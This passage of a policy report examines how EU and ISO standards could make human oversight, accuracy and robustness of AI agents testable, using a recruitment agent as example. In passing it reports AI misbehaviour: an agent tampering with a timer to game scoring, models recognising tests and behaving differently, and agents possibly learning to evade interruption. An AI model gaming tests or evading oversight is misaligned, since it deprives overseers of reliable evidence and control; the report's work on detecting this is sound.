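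### What the European draft covers

JTC 21's draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is further along than the drafts on accuracy and robustness. DIN published it for comment on 7 August 2026, and the German enquiry closed on 7 October. If the draft took as long as EN 18286 from enquiry to citation, the Commission would cite it in late July 2027, about four months before the duties for recruitment begin.

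The contents list that DIN published begins with risk management and includes headings for risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". A reaction timeframe is presumably the time a person has to prevent harm. If a recruitment agent sends one email per second, it can reject 400 applicants in 6 minutes and 40 seconds, so a recruiter who checks the screen every half hour is too late.

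The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories. For the recruitment agent, they might work as follows:

- Retrospective review: every Friday, a recruiter examines a sample of the week's rejections.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the software alerts a recruiter when the agent has rejected 50 applicants in a row.
- Continuous monitoring: a recruiter watches the agent's actions as they happen.

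None of these headings names approval before each action, although one of the clauses may include it. In a non-binding guide, the Spanish agency for AI supervision (AESIA, 2025) usually recommends prior approval for high-risk systems, even when there are many actions to approve. It advises against relying on later correction because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise says oversight during operation may matter most, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect.

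Further headings cover measures that the deployer carries out, training material, and separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for reaching a safe state. One heading, "Testing for automation bias", goes further than the Act, which mentions only awareness. That clause shares a page with four other headings, and the draft's only annex maps its clauses to the Act. This leaves room for a duty to test, but hardly for a full procedure with sample sizes, types of error and a pass mark. Without such a procedure, one assessor could accept a test with five reviewers while another insisted on fifty.

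### What the international texts add

SC 42's technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), provides useful concepts for the moment when a person takes over. It covers whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes between system and person, what resources the transfer takes, and how to handle uncertainty during it.

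Suppose a recruiter takes over when the agent has processed 250 of 400 applications. The recruiter needs to see which 250 they are and what the agent did with each. If finding out takes 20 minutes, those minutes count as part of the transfer. The agent may also have scheduled an interview invitation to go out five minutes later. The recruiter may assume that it won't be sent, while the calendar software still has instructions to send it.

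An assessor could measure each of these points. According to ISO/IEC, the specification also has headings for span of control, engaging and disengaging control, and testing. A European standard could borrow this structure and add time limits for particular uses.

SC 42's separate project on oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is less suitable as a source of tests. It extends TS 8200, applies to all types of organisations, and reached the enquiry stage in November 2025. Because it offers guidance, it may help a company design oversight but would not give an assessor grounds to fail an agent.

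### Testing the controls

To test a stop function, an assessor could run the recruitment agent on test applications, press stop at random moments and record how long it continues to act. A standard could require that no email, database change or calendar entry leaves the system more than two seconds after the command. After n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true failure rate is roughly 3/n. A hundred clean trials suggest a rate below 3%, and 300, which a program could run overnight, suggest a rate below 1%.

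The stop also has to reach everything the agent has started. If the agent has scheduled 200 emails on a mail server for five o'clock, or passed part of its work to another agent, halting the first program won't stop those tasks. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, could lead an agent to evade oversight. For example, if interruptions lowered its rewards during training, it might learn to act in ways that lead to fewer interruptions. The assessor should therefore check what the mail server and the database actually do, not just whether the screen displays "stopped".

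A standard would have to define "safe state" for each type of agent. For a recruitment agent, it could mean that no messages are waiting to be sent, every unfinished application has the status "undecided", and the recruiter has a list of completed actions. Otherwise, a provider could claim that its agent had stopped safely even though it had marked 150 people as rejected with no human review.

The other functions apply at different times. A recruiter can disregard a ranking, override it by moving an applicant from the rejections to the interview list, or reverse a rejection by withdrawing it after the agent has acted. To test overrides, an assessor could change 50 decisions, let the agent finish the vacancy and count how many it changes back. Reversal is harder to test because the software can restore an applicant's status in the database but cannot undo the effect of a rejection email the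 applicant has already read.

The table sorts the main demands by what their success depends on.

| Question | Possible test | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent stop in time? | Stop it at random moments and time it | Software and connected tools |
| Does an override last? | Change decisions and let the agent continue | Software |
| Can people undo an action? | Try to reverse each type of action | Software, and whoever has received the result |
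| Does an alert arrive in time? | Create known faults and time the alert | Software and its alarm settings |
| Does the recruiter understand the output? | Ask recruiters to explain sample decisions | Display, training and recruiter |
| Does the recruiter notice a wrong action? | Plant errors and count how many the recruiter catches | Recruiter, workload, setting and type of error |

A committee could write firm limits for the first four questions fairly soon. The last two need experiments with people.

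### How well do people supervise machines?

In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Human oversight that is triggered by alerts could fail in the same way. People who expect an alarm may look less carefully, so when the alarm misses something, they can do worse than people who have no alarm.

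Professional experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. These radiologists knew how to read a mammogram without help, so a lack of competence doesn't fully explain their errors.

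The experiment closest to the recruitment agent example is by Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, who in 2025 had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes.

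The participants worked online and faced no consequences for their hiring choices, so professional recruiters might do better. Recruiters might also do worse late in the day with 300 applications left to review. Awareness had a modest effect compared with the recommendations, which is a reason to test what reviewers do and not only what they know.

Most data on real agents come from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless. But users who approve nearly every request have little reason to expect the next one to be different.

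A month earlier, Anthropic had found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of oversight, because users may approve actions without reading them or follow the agent closely without approving each step.

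### Checklist or experiment?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to assess oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers supervise the system for a set time while researchers record whether the reviewers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the outputs properly.

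The checklist is easy to apply, but a company could pass it with oversight that does not work. The experiment measures the effect of oversight directly, but it requires expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not hold in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by adding an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. For the recruitment agent, that rule would probably trigger too few experiments. The checklist result is usually clear, because the training certificate either exists or does not, but it is weak evidence of how well the recruiter performs.

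AESIA's guide proposes a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, so that the deployer can test whether its staff catch them. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it in tests before launch and in staff training. The guide does not specify how many errors to plant or how many the staff must find.

### A reviewer and 50 planted errors

Suppose the agent proposes 400 actions, mostly rejections, and a recruiter has to approve each one. At one minute each, the review takes 6 hours and 40 minutes without a break, almost a full working day. An assessor has planted 50 errors among the 400, such as rejecting an applicant who meets every requirement or addressing an invitation to the wrong person. The recruiter catches 45 of them.

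The measured detection rate is 90%, but 50 errors are a small sample. A common formula for the 95% interval, Wilson's, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n the number of errors and z = 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, this gives 0.871 ± 0.085, or roughly 79% to 96%. The recruiter might miss one error in five or one in 25. With 180 of 200 errors caught, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 93%, but if one action in eight still contained an error, the recruiter would have to review 1,600 actions. That would take almost 27 hours.

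The assessor also has to count false alarms. A recruiter who blocks every action catches all 50 errors and makes the agent useless. On this basis, a standard for recruitment agents could require the following:

- The provider states how many actions a reviewer can check per hour, and the agent pauses when more are waiting than the reviewers on duty can handle.
- Reviewers work at the stated pace for a full shift, with planted errors of every type that the provider has identified in its risk assessment.
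- The lower end of the 95% interval for detection is at least 75%, and reviewers block no more than 5% of correct actions.
- The provider repeats the test after changing the model, the review screen or the pace.

With 50 planted errors, a reviewer would have to catch at least 44 to pass. The figures of 75% and 5% are invented, and a committee would have to justify its own. If the committee let the provider choose the figures, the provider would have the same freedom it has in setting its criteria for acceptable risk. The limit on waiting actions may be the most useful of these rules, because an assessor can check it by testing the software alone and it protects every reviewer from overload.

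It is less clear who should take the test, because the provider does not employ the recruiters who will use its agent. The provider could test the review screen on a panel of, say, 20 recruiters from different companies, and each employer could give its own staff a shorter test with the forced error mode. The assessor should report each panel member's result, because an average of 90% could include someone who caught only 60% of the errors.

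### What the test would miss

In the example, one action in eight contains an error. A good agent might make an error in only one action in 100, and people tend to miss rare things. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading applications is a different task, so these figures would not apply, but a test with many errors probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors in normal work.

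Reviewers also behave differently when they know somebody is testing them. Airports deal with both problems by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans of real luggage. An employer could add two fictional applicants to each working day's 400 actions and collect 50 planted errors in five weeks. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because they could cause harm in real use. Fictional applicants with blocked email addresses would avoid most of that harm, although staff might reasonably object to permanent secret testing.

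Assessors also can only plant errors they have thought of. A recruiter may catch an invitation sent to the wrong person but miss that an agent rejects slightly too many applicants over 50, because each rejection looks defensible by itself. To find such patterns, the employer has to compare results across groups, which a person approving single actions cannot do. Langer and colleagues add that fairness questions often have no agreed correct answer against which to judge the reviewer.

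The result may also become outdated. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A detection rate measured with one model may therefore overstate detection with its successor, even if the same recruiter uses the same screen.

Finally, a test with planted errors does not reproduce the pressures of the job. Nobody minds if the recruiter blocks an action during the test, but in real use a manager may ask why the vacancy is taking so long. The table of contents of the EDPS paper lists two common assumptions about overseers, that they are able to do the task and that they have "fitting intentions". Planted errors test ability much better than intentions.

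### Irreversible actions and agents faster than people

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that Article 14 makes stopping an agent seem simpler than it is. An agent that places orders or carries out transactions may do things nobody can undo, may have no clear safe state to return to, and may act faster than any person can react. They want more emphasis on technical measures such as anomaly detection and automatic logging, and less on human attention.

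If an agent takes r actions per second, a person takes t seconds to notice a problem, and the system takes s seconds to halt, the agent will take about r × (t + s) further actions before it stops. If it sends one rejection email per second, the person takes 90 seconds to notice a fault, and the system takes two seconds to halt, 92 applicants receive a rejection after the fault appears. Halving the system's halting time would spare one of them a rejection. The standard therefore gains little from a stricter limit on halting time when most of the delay comes from the person.

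Delaying consequential actions would be more effective. The agent could rank applicants at full speed but hold every rejection for 24 hours, during which a recruiter could cancel it. A standard could require the delay to be longer than the reaction time measured in tests, and an assessor could check the delay by timing it. This would do the employer little harm in recruitment, but it would be unacceptable for an agent that has to block a fraudulent payment within seconds.

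Financial firms have experience with systems that fast. In 2012, trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff were present, but they initially made the fault worse when they tried to fix it. EU rules now require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, and to have automatic limits that block excessive orders before they reach the market. The limits are needed as well because cancelling orders cannot undo completed trades.

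The same combination could work for AI agents. Where a person cannot react in time, the standard could require a limit that the software enforces, such as a maximum of 20 rejections per hour without a recruiter's approval. Such a rule could fit under the draft's heading on technically infeasible intervention. The standard would also need to prevent providers from declaring human intervention infeasible just because it would slow their agent down. It could reasonably require them to show that the delay would defeat the system's purpose.

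Stricter treatment of irreversible actions has political support. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group issued a joint statement in November calling for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. A standard could apply this to each of an agent's functions, for example by requiring approval to send a rejection but not to read a CV.

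### Does the overseer merely absorb the blame?

Critics of human oversight object that it can protect the company better than the people affected. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the overseer a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs blame as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation.

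The recruitment agent could put an employee in a similar position. The employer's records would show that a named recruiter had approved each of 400 rejections, but not that the recruiter had ten seconds for each. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that companies often give the oversight role to someone they already employ or rehire, and that the systems penalise the person who overrides them. McClune also cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it. People with too much to check may hand the checking to a machine.

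In a 2021 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people are mostly unable to carry out the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look legitimate. If he is right, a standard with a detailed chapter on oversight could do harm by encouraging employers to use agents they would otherwise consider too risky.

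The evidence on automation bias supports much of this criticism, but it doesn't justify dropping human oversight from standards. Without oversight, the rejected nurse who took parental leave might have nobody to appeal to who could change the decision. Green would require organisations to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use the system. A test with planted errors would supply some of that evidence. If reviewers caught only half the errors at the pace the employer wanted, the employer would know beforehand that the job was impossible and could hardly blame the recruiter afterwards.

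The standard could also require assessors to test whether overseers have real authority. A British parliamentary committee stated in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and that reviewers must be informed and independent. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that they need permission and practical power to act in the time available. An assessor could check whether a recruiter can stop the agent without asking a manager, whether the software demands a long explanation for an override but none for an approval, and whether the employer counts overrides against its staff. These checks would rely on documents and interviews, so they would be less exact than measuring a stopping time, but they would reveal the worst arrangements.

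Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, considered an organisation's overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. Holding the organisation accountable would make it harder for an employer to shift responsibility to a recruiter. But accountability works mainly after harm has happened, and only if somebody discovers it. An applicant who never learns why they were rejected is better served by a recruiter with enough time to read the application.

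## Can an agent's accuracy and robustness be made testable?

Laboratories can measure how often an AI agent completes a task, how much its results vary between runs and how it copes when a tool fails. They have more trouble choosing tasks that resemble real use, grading the results and running enough tests to detect rare failures. Article 15 of the AI Act settles none of these points, and the European standards that should do so are at an early stage.

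### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The article mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans among the solutions. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later ones.

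The duty to declare accuracy is the easiest for an assessor to test. If the recruitment agent's manual states a limit of 3% wrongful rejections, a laboratory can check this. But Article 15 does not specify which applicants the provider must test the agent on, how many, or how certain the provider must be of the result.

Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) were unsure whether anyone was developing them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a questionnaire for recruitment systems that asks providers whether they have checked for EU-approved benchmarks, but none seem to exist. The questionnaire also asks whether the design ensures "an appropriate level of accuracy", which repeats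 the phrase that needs defining.

DIN listed no draft of prEN 18229-4 on accuracy or prEN 18229-5 on robustness when the two projects began in August 2026. StandICT.eu said in an undated appeal, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, that the drafters were "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects. The appeal cites the Commission's first request, so it probably dates from before June 2025.

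Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to support procedures and leave the main choices to providers. They argue that standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and that scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across fields.

### What counts as accurate?

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of correct predictions, which can be misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

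The recruitment agent has the same problem. If 20 of 400 applicants are qualified, an agent that rejects everyone is right about 380 of them, or 95%. Now suppose a better agent invites 25 people, of whom 15 are qualified. Its accuracy is 96.25%, barely higher. Two other metrics are more informative:

- Recall is the share of qualified applicants whom the agent invites, here 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of invited applicants who are qualified, here 15 of 25, or 60%.

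Applicants care mainly about recall, because the missing 25% are wrongful rejections. The employer may care more about precision, since every interview with an unsuitable applicant takes time. Developers often combine the two in one score, but then a reader cannot tell which error the agent makes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall separately.

All these metrics need a correct answer for each applicant. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) objects that many tasks for agents have no correct answer, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, where an agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The paper also doubts that the Act's consistency requirement helps, because developers usually measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

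The objection is strong against the statistical metric but weaker against Article 15, because the Commission's request defines accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task. An assessor can often check the final state without prescribing one right answer. For the recruitment agent, the conditions might be that every applicant receives exactly one message, no interviews overlap and nobody without the required nursing licence gets an invitation. Many runs could satisfy all three. Choosing the best five of 30 qualified nurses is harder to grade, and a standard could at most require that the agent's choices fall within the range of disagreement among experienced recruiters.

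### Robustness as an unchanged answer

ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No laboratory can test every circumstance, so engineers use narrower definitions. The best known applies to classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to a category.

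A classifier f is robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d measures how far apart two inputs are. In other words, no change up to size ε alters the answer. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a car. The network might have to give the same answer for every rotation of up to five degrees.

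Suppose a program invites an applicant if twice their years of experience plus their test score is at least 16. An applicant with five years and a score of 8 gets 18 points and is invited. Let the distance be the larger of the changes in the two numbers. If neither changes by more than 0.5, the total falls by at most 1.5, to 16.5, so the program still invites the applicant. This one calculation proves the result for infinitely many inputs. With ε = 1 the property fails, because four years and a score of 7 give only 15 points.

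Part 2 covers mathematical methods that do the same for neural networks. They produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. When they reach a conclusion, the requirement is as determinate as any in this field. But the guarantee covers only inputs near the one tested, and it doesn't show that the answer is right, since a program that rejects everyone is perfectly robust however much the input changes.

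### Why the definition does not fit agents

An agent's inputs are largely text, and there is no good measure of distance between texts. "I have a nursing licence" and "I had a nursing licence" differ by two letters, but a person who writes the second may no longer be allowed to work as a nurse. A complete rewrite of the first sentence could mean the same thing. ISO notes that there are infinitely many valid English sentences, and that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, pose many challenges for formal proof.

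The "same answer" is also hard to define when many answers are acceptable. The agent can read the applications in a different order, word an invitation differently or propose Tuesday instead of Wednesday. A test that required identical output would fail a good agent for harmless variation.

Finally, an agent's actions change what it encounters next. If it offers a candidate Tuesday, the candidate may decline, accept or ask about parking. Part 2 addresses this with reachability, which is whether an agent can get into a forbidden set of states. In its example, an aircraft's collision avoidance system must never reach a collision. Checking this requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, and engineers can model the motion of two aircraft much better than the replies of 400 applicants.

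In December 2025, ISO (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, that takes this limit into account. It recommends statistical tests of an agent's sequences only if the range of possible outputs is small enough. Even with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there would be 10^20 sequences, which would take a computer about three million years to check at a million per second.

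### Altered conditions

Assessors can still change something and check whether the result stays acceptable. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides this test into two questions: which aspect of performance should remain stable, and against which changes?

The right test depends heavily on how the system is used. Tamponi and colleagues compare two networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer network on deliberately manipulated images. They trained the tuberculosis network on Chinese X-rays and tested it on American ones. Using the same robustness test for both would have missed the main concern in at least one case.

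For the recruitment agent, a laboratory could make these changes:

| Change | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Applications arrive in a different order | The same people receive invitations |
| The recruiter rewords the instruction | The same people receive invitations |
| The calendar stops responding | The agent books nothing and alerts the recruiter |
| The database returns an empty file for one applicant | The agent does not reject that applicant |

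When a tool fails, a robust agent should do something different, so "unchanged output" is the wrong criterion for agents, as the last two rows show.

Part 3 would require tests of single disturbances and of "meaningful combinations". Ten disturbances can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the provider would have considerable choice over which combinations to treat as meaningful.

Under one of the draft's methods, a system is robust if its performance drops by less than a set limit between normal and disturbed conditions. On its own, this test can favour a bad product. If the limit is two percentage points, an agent that fails 20% of runs normally and 21% when the calendar is slow would pass, while one that goes from 1% to 4% would not. A standard for agents would therefore also need a limit on the failure rate under disturbance.

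Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents better than Article 15's other concepts, but they criticise the Act for treating it mainly as resistance to technical faults. They point to an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. Months later, an improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

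The customers were different and many tried to exploit the agent, so this could happen without any software fault. Two offices are too few to measure a failure rate, but they show why an agent's good results in the provider's own building are weak evidence of how it will perform in another customer's building.

### Repeated runs

Most benchmarks report an average, which does not reveal whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Consider two agents that each handle ten vacancies five times:

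| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on eight ordinary vacancies | 80% | 100% |
| Success on two unusual vacancies | 80% | 0% |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Expected share of vacancies on which all five runs succeed | 33% | 80% |

The last figure for A is 0.8^5. An employer could use B safely by giving the unusual vacancies to a person, but would never know when A was about to fail. The two would rate as equal under a standard that required only the average.

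In 2024 Yao and colleagues built a similar measure into τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it tried each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. The model is long outdated, but the measure can be used on any agent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changes, predictability of failures, and safety, which includes how severe the failures are. Tests of 14 models on two benchmarks found that reliability had improved only slightly, and much less than capability. Developers have released stronger models since, so the finding may not describe today's agents. The metrics are more useful to a standards committee than the ranking of models,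 because they show that reliability can be measured separately from capability.

A standard needs separate limits for errors of different severity, since an email that reveals one applicant's illness to another does much more harm than an unfinished vacancy. To use invented figures, a committee could allow up to 5% unfinished vacancies, 1% wrongly addressed invitations and 0.1% disclosures of health data. The strictest limit would determine how much testing the provider has to do.

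### How many runs are enough?

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.7% of the steps.

Real steps are rarely independent. An agent may notice that it has booked the wrong room and correct the booking. If it repairs four out of five errors, the effective success rate per step rises to 99% and the task succeeds about 82% of the time. Several errors can also share a cause, such as a misread job description that spoils everything after it. Testing single steps therefore cannot replace testing whole tasks.

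Rare failures require many runs. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − q)^n. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 1 in 1,000, the laboratory needs

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

runs without a failure. A 5% limit needs only 59. If one failure occurs, the laboratory needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

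The machine time is affordable for many agents. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. At that price 2,995 runs would cost about $5,500, though a run that handles a whole vacancy would probably cost more. Checking the results is the larger expense. At half an hour per run, one person would need about 1,500 hours to check them all, which is most of a working year.

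The calculation also assumes that each run is an independent sample. Suppose the laboratory has only 30 vacancies and runs the agent on each about 100 times. Runs on the same vacancy tend to succeed or fail together, so statisticians use an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per vacancy and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.2, the 2,995 runs are equivalent to only about 144 independent ones. The laboratory could then claim a failure rate below roughly 2%, not 0.1%.

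Even a test on 2,995 different vacancies supports a claim only about similar vacancies. If all the applications were in English, the result is weak evidence about applications in Greek.

### Faulty benchmarks and automated graders

Because people cannot read thousands of runs, laboratories let programs or other AI models grade them. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues found that faults in the tasks or grading of agent benchmarks could distort performance estimates by up to 100% in relative terms. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, because some customers asked for changes that the rules forbade, and leaving the database alone then counted as success.

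Graders can be too strict as well. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was for a time the best-known test of programming agents. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that its models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. If a standard set a pass mark, such errors would keep sound products off the market.

Agents may also exploit the grader. In June 2025 METR found that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. On one task scored by speed, the agent tampered with the timer. The recruitment agent might similarly mark every application as "reviewed" if the grader checked only that field.

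Committees can handle a grader's ordinary mistakes if they know how common they are. Suppose the recruitment agent fails 2% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but also flags 3% of good runs. It reports a failure rate of

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.7%

which is more than double the true rate. A laboratory that has checked a sample by hand can correct this by subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates: (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.03) = 2%.

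For very rare failures, the correction becomes unreliable because false alarms far outnumber real failures. People can instead recheck every run the grading program flags, about 90 out of 2,995, but they would still miss the failures it did not flag. A standard should require the provider to state how often the program flags successful runs and how often it misses failures, based on runs that people have graded without seeing the program's results.

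### When laboratories disagree

Two laboratories can honestly test the same agent and get different results because their test settings differ. One may stop a run after 50 steps and the other after 200. They may use different graders, or only one may let the agent retry a failed task. In the experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, letting models reason for longer reduced accuracy in most comparisons, so a laboratory cannot assume that a more generous setting will improve an agent's results.

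In January 2026, an international network of national AI institutes published its third joint testing exercise, the first to focus on agents. The network includes institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, as well as the European Commission. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity. The participants ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks.

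The network focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. That was a reasonable priority, but as a result the exercise produced no pass mark or margin of error that JTC 21 could copy.

The ISO 5725 series describes a routine method that chemists and engineers use to find such a margin. Several laboratories measure the same thing, and statisticians separate the variation within laboratories from the variation between them. Suppose five laboratories each run the recruitment agent 1,000 times and measure failure rates of 2.1%, 2.6%, 3.0%, 4.8% and 5.5%. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, but the standard deviation of these results is about 1.5 points, so most of the disagreement must come from differences in how the laboratories work.

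If JTC 21 set a 4% limit using this method, whether the agent passed would depend on which laboratory tested it. The committee should fix the settings and repeat the comparison before it sets any limit. This would take months and need public money, since no single provider has much reason to pay for it.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is less useful if the agent behaves differently during it. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models about 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both recognised tests more easily when the records came from agents.

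Gardhouse and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents behave differently when they expect monitoring. The study measured only whether models could recognise a test, not whether they then behaved differently. In 2025, Anthropic provided some evidence that they do. When it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases.

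Car regulators have dealt with a deliberate version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce emissions only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU later added emissions tests on public roads.

An assessor of recruitment agents could likewise use copies of real vacancies, with realistic names, delays and spelling mistakes. The assessor could also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its logs from ordinary use. If the agent asks a recruiter for help in 10% of test cases but only 1% of real ones, the test result is less trustworthy, whatever the reason for the difference.

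### Tests that become targets

Once a score decides whether a product can be sold, providers have a reason to optimise for it. Some of this is harmless or even useful, since fixing the failures a good test reveals improves the agent. The score becomes misleading when it rises and performance in use does not. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some of the benchmark's tasks or their solutions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training.

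Secrecy solves only part of the problem, because providers can also take the test repeatedly. Suppose an agent passes if it rejects at most 5% of 200 qualified applicants. An agent whose true rejection rate is 6% has about a 34% chance of passing by luck. If the provider submits five slightly different versions that are all equally bad, each tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%.

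*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4. To prevent providers from reporting only their best results, a standard should require them to register each test beforehand and disclose every attempt, as medical researchers do for clinical trials.

### A fixed benchmark, a method or a margin of error?

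JTC 21 could write a fixed benchmark into the standard, with its tasks, settings and pass mark. This would make products easy to compare and spare small providers from having to design a test. If the committee also fixed the grader, assessors would mostly agree. But a single benchmark is unlikely to resemble the work of both a hospital and a software company. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, much faster than the Commission can cite a new edition of the standard.

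A second option is to standardise the test method and set the threshold according to the use. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series already works this way. Its main methods require a threshold "ahead of the assessment", based on the task and context, and a system passes if its measured rate is lower. The draft has two weaknesses that JTC 21 should avoid:

- If the provider has set no threshold at the start, it may set one during development in the light of a baseline performance evaluation. It could therefore measure first and choose a limit that its system already meets.
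- The clauses on thresholds compare the measured rate with the limit without any margin for chance. A provider that tests 50 cases could pass by luck more easily than one that tests 5,000.

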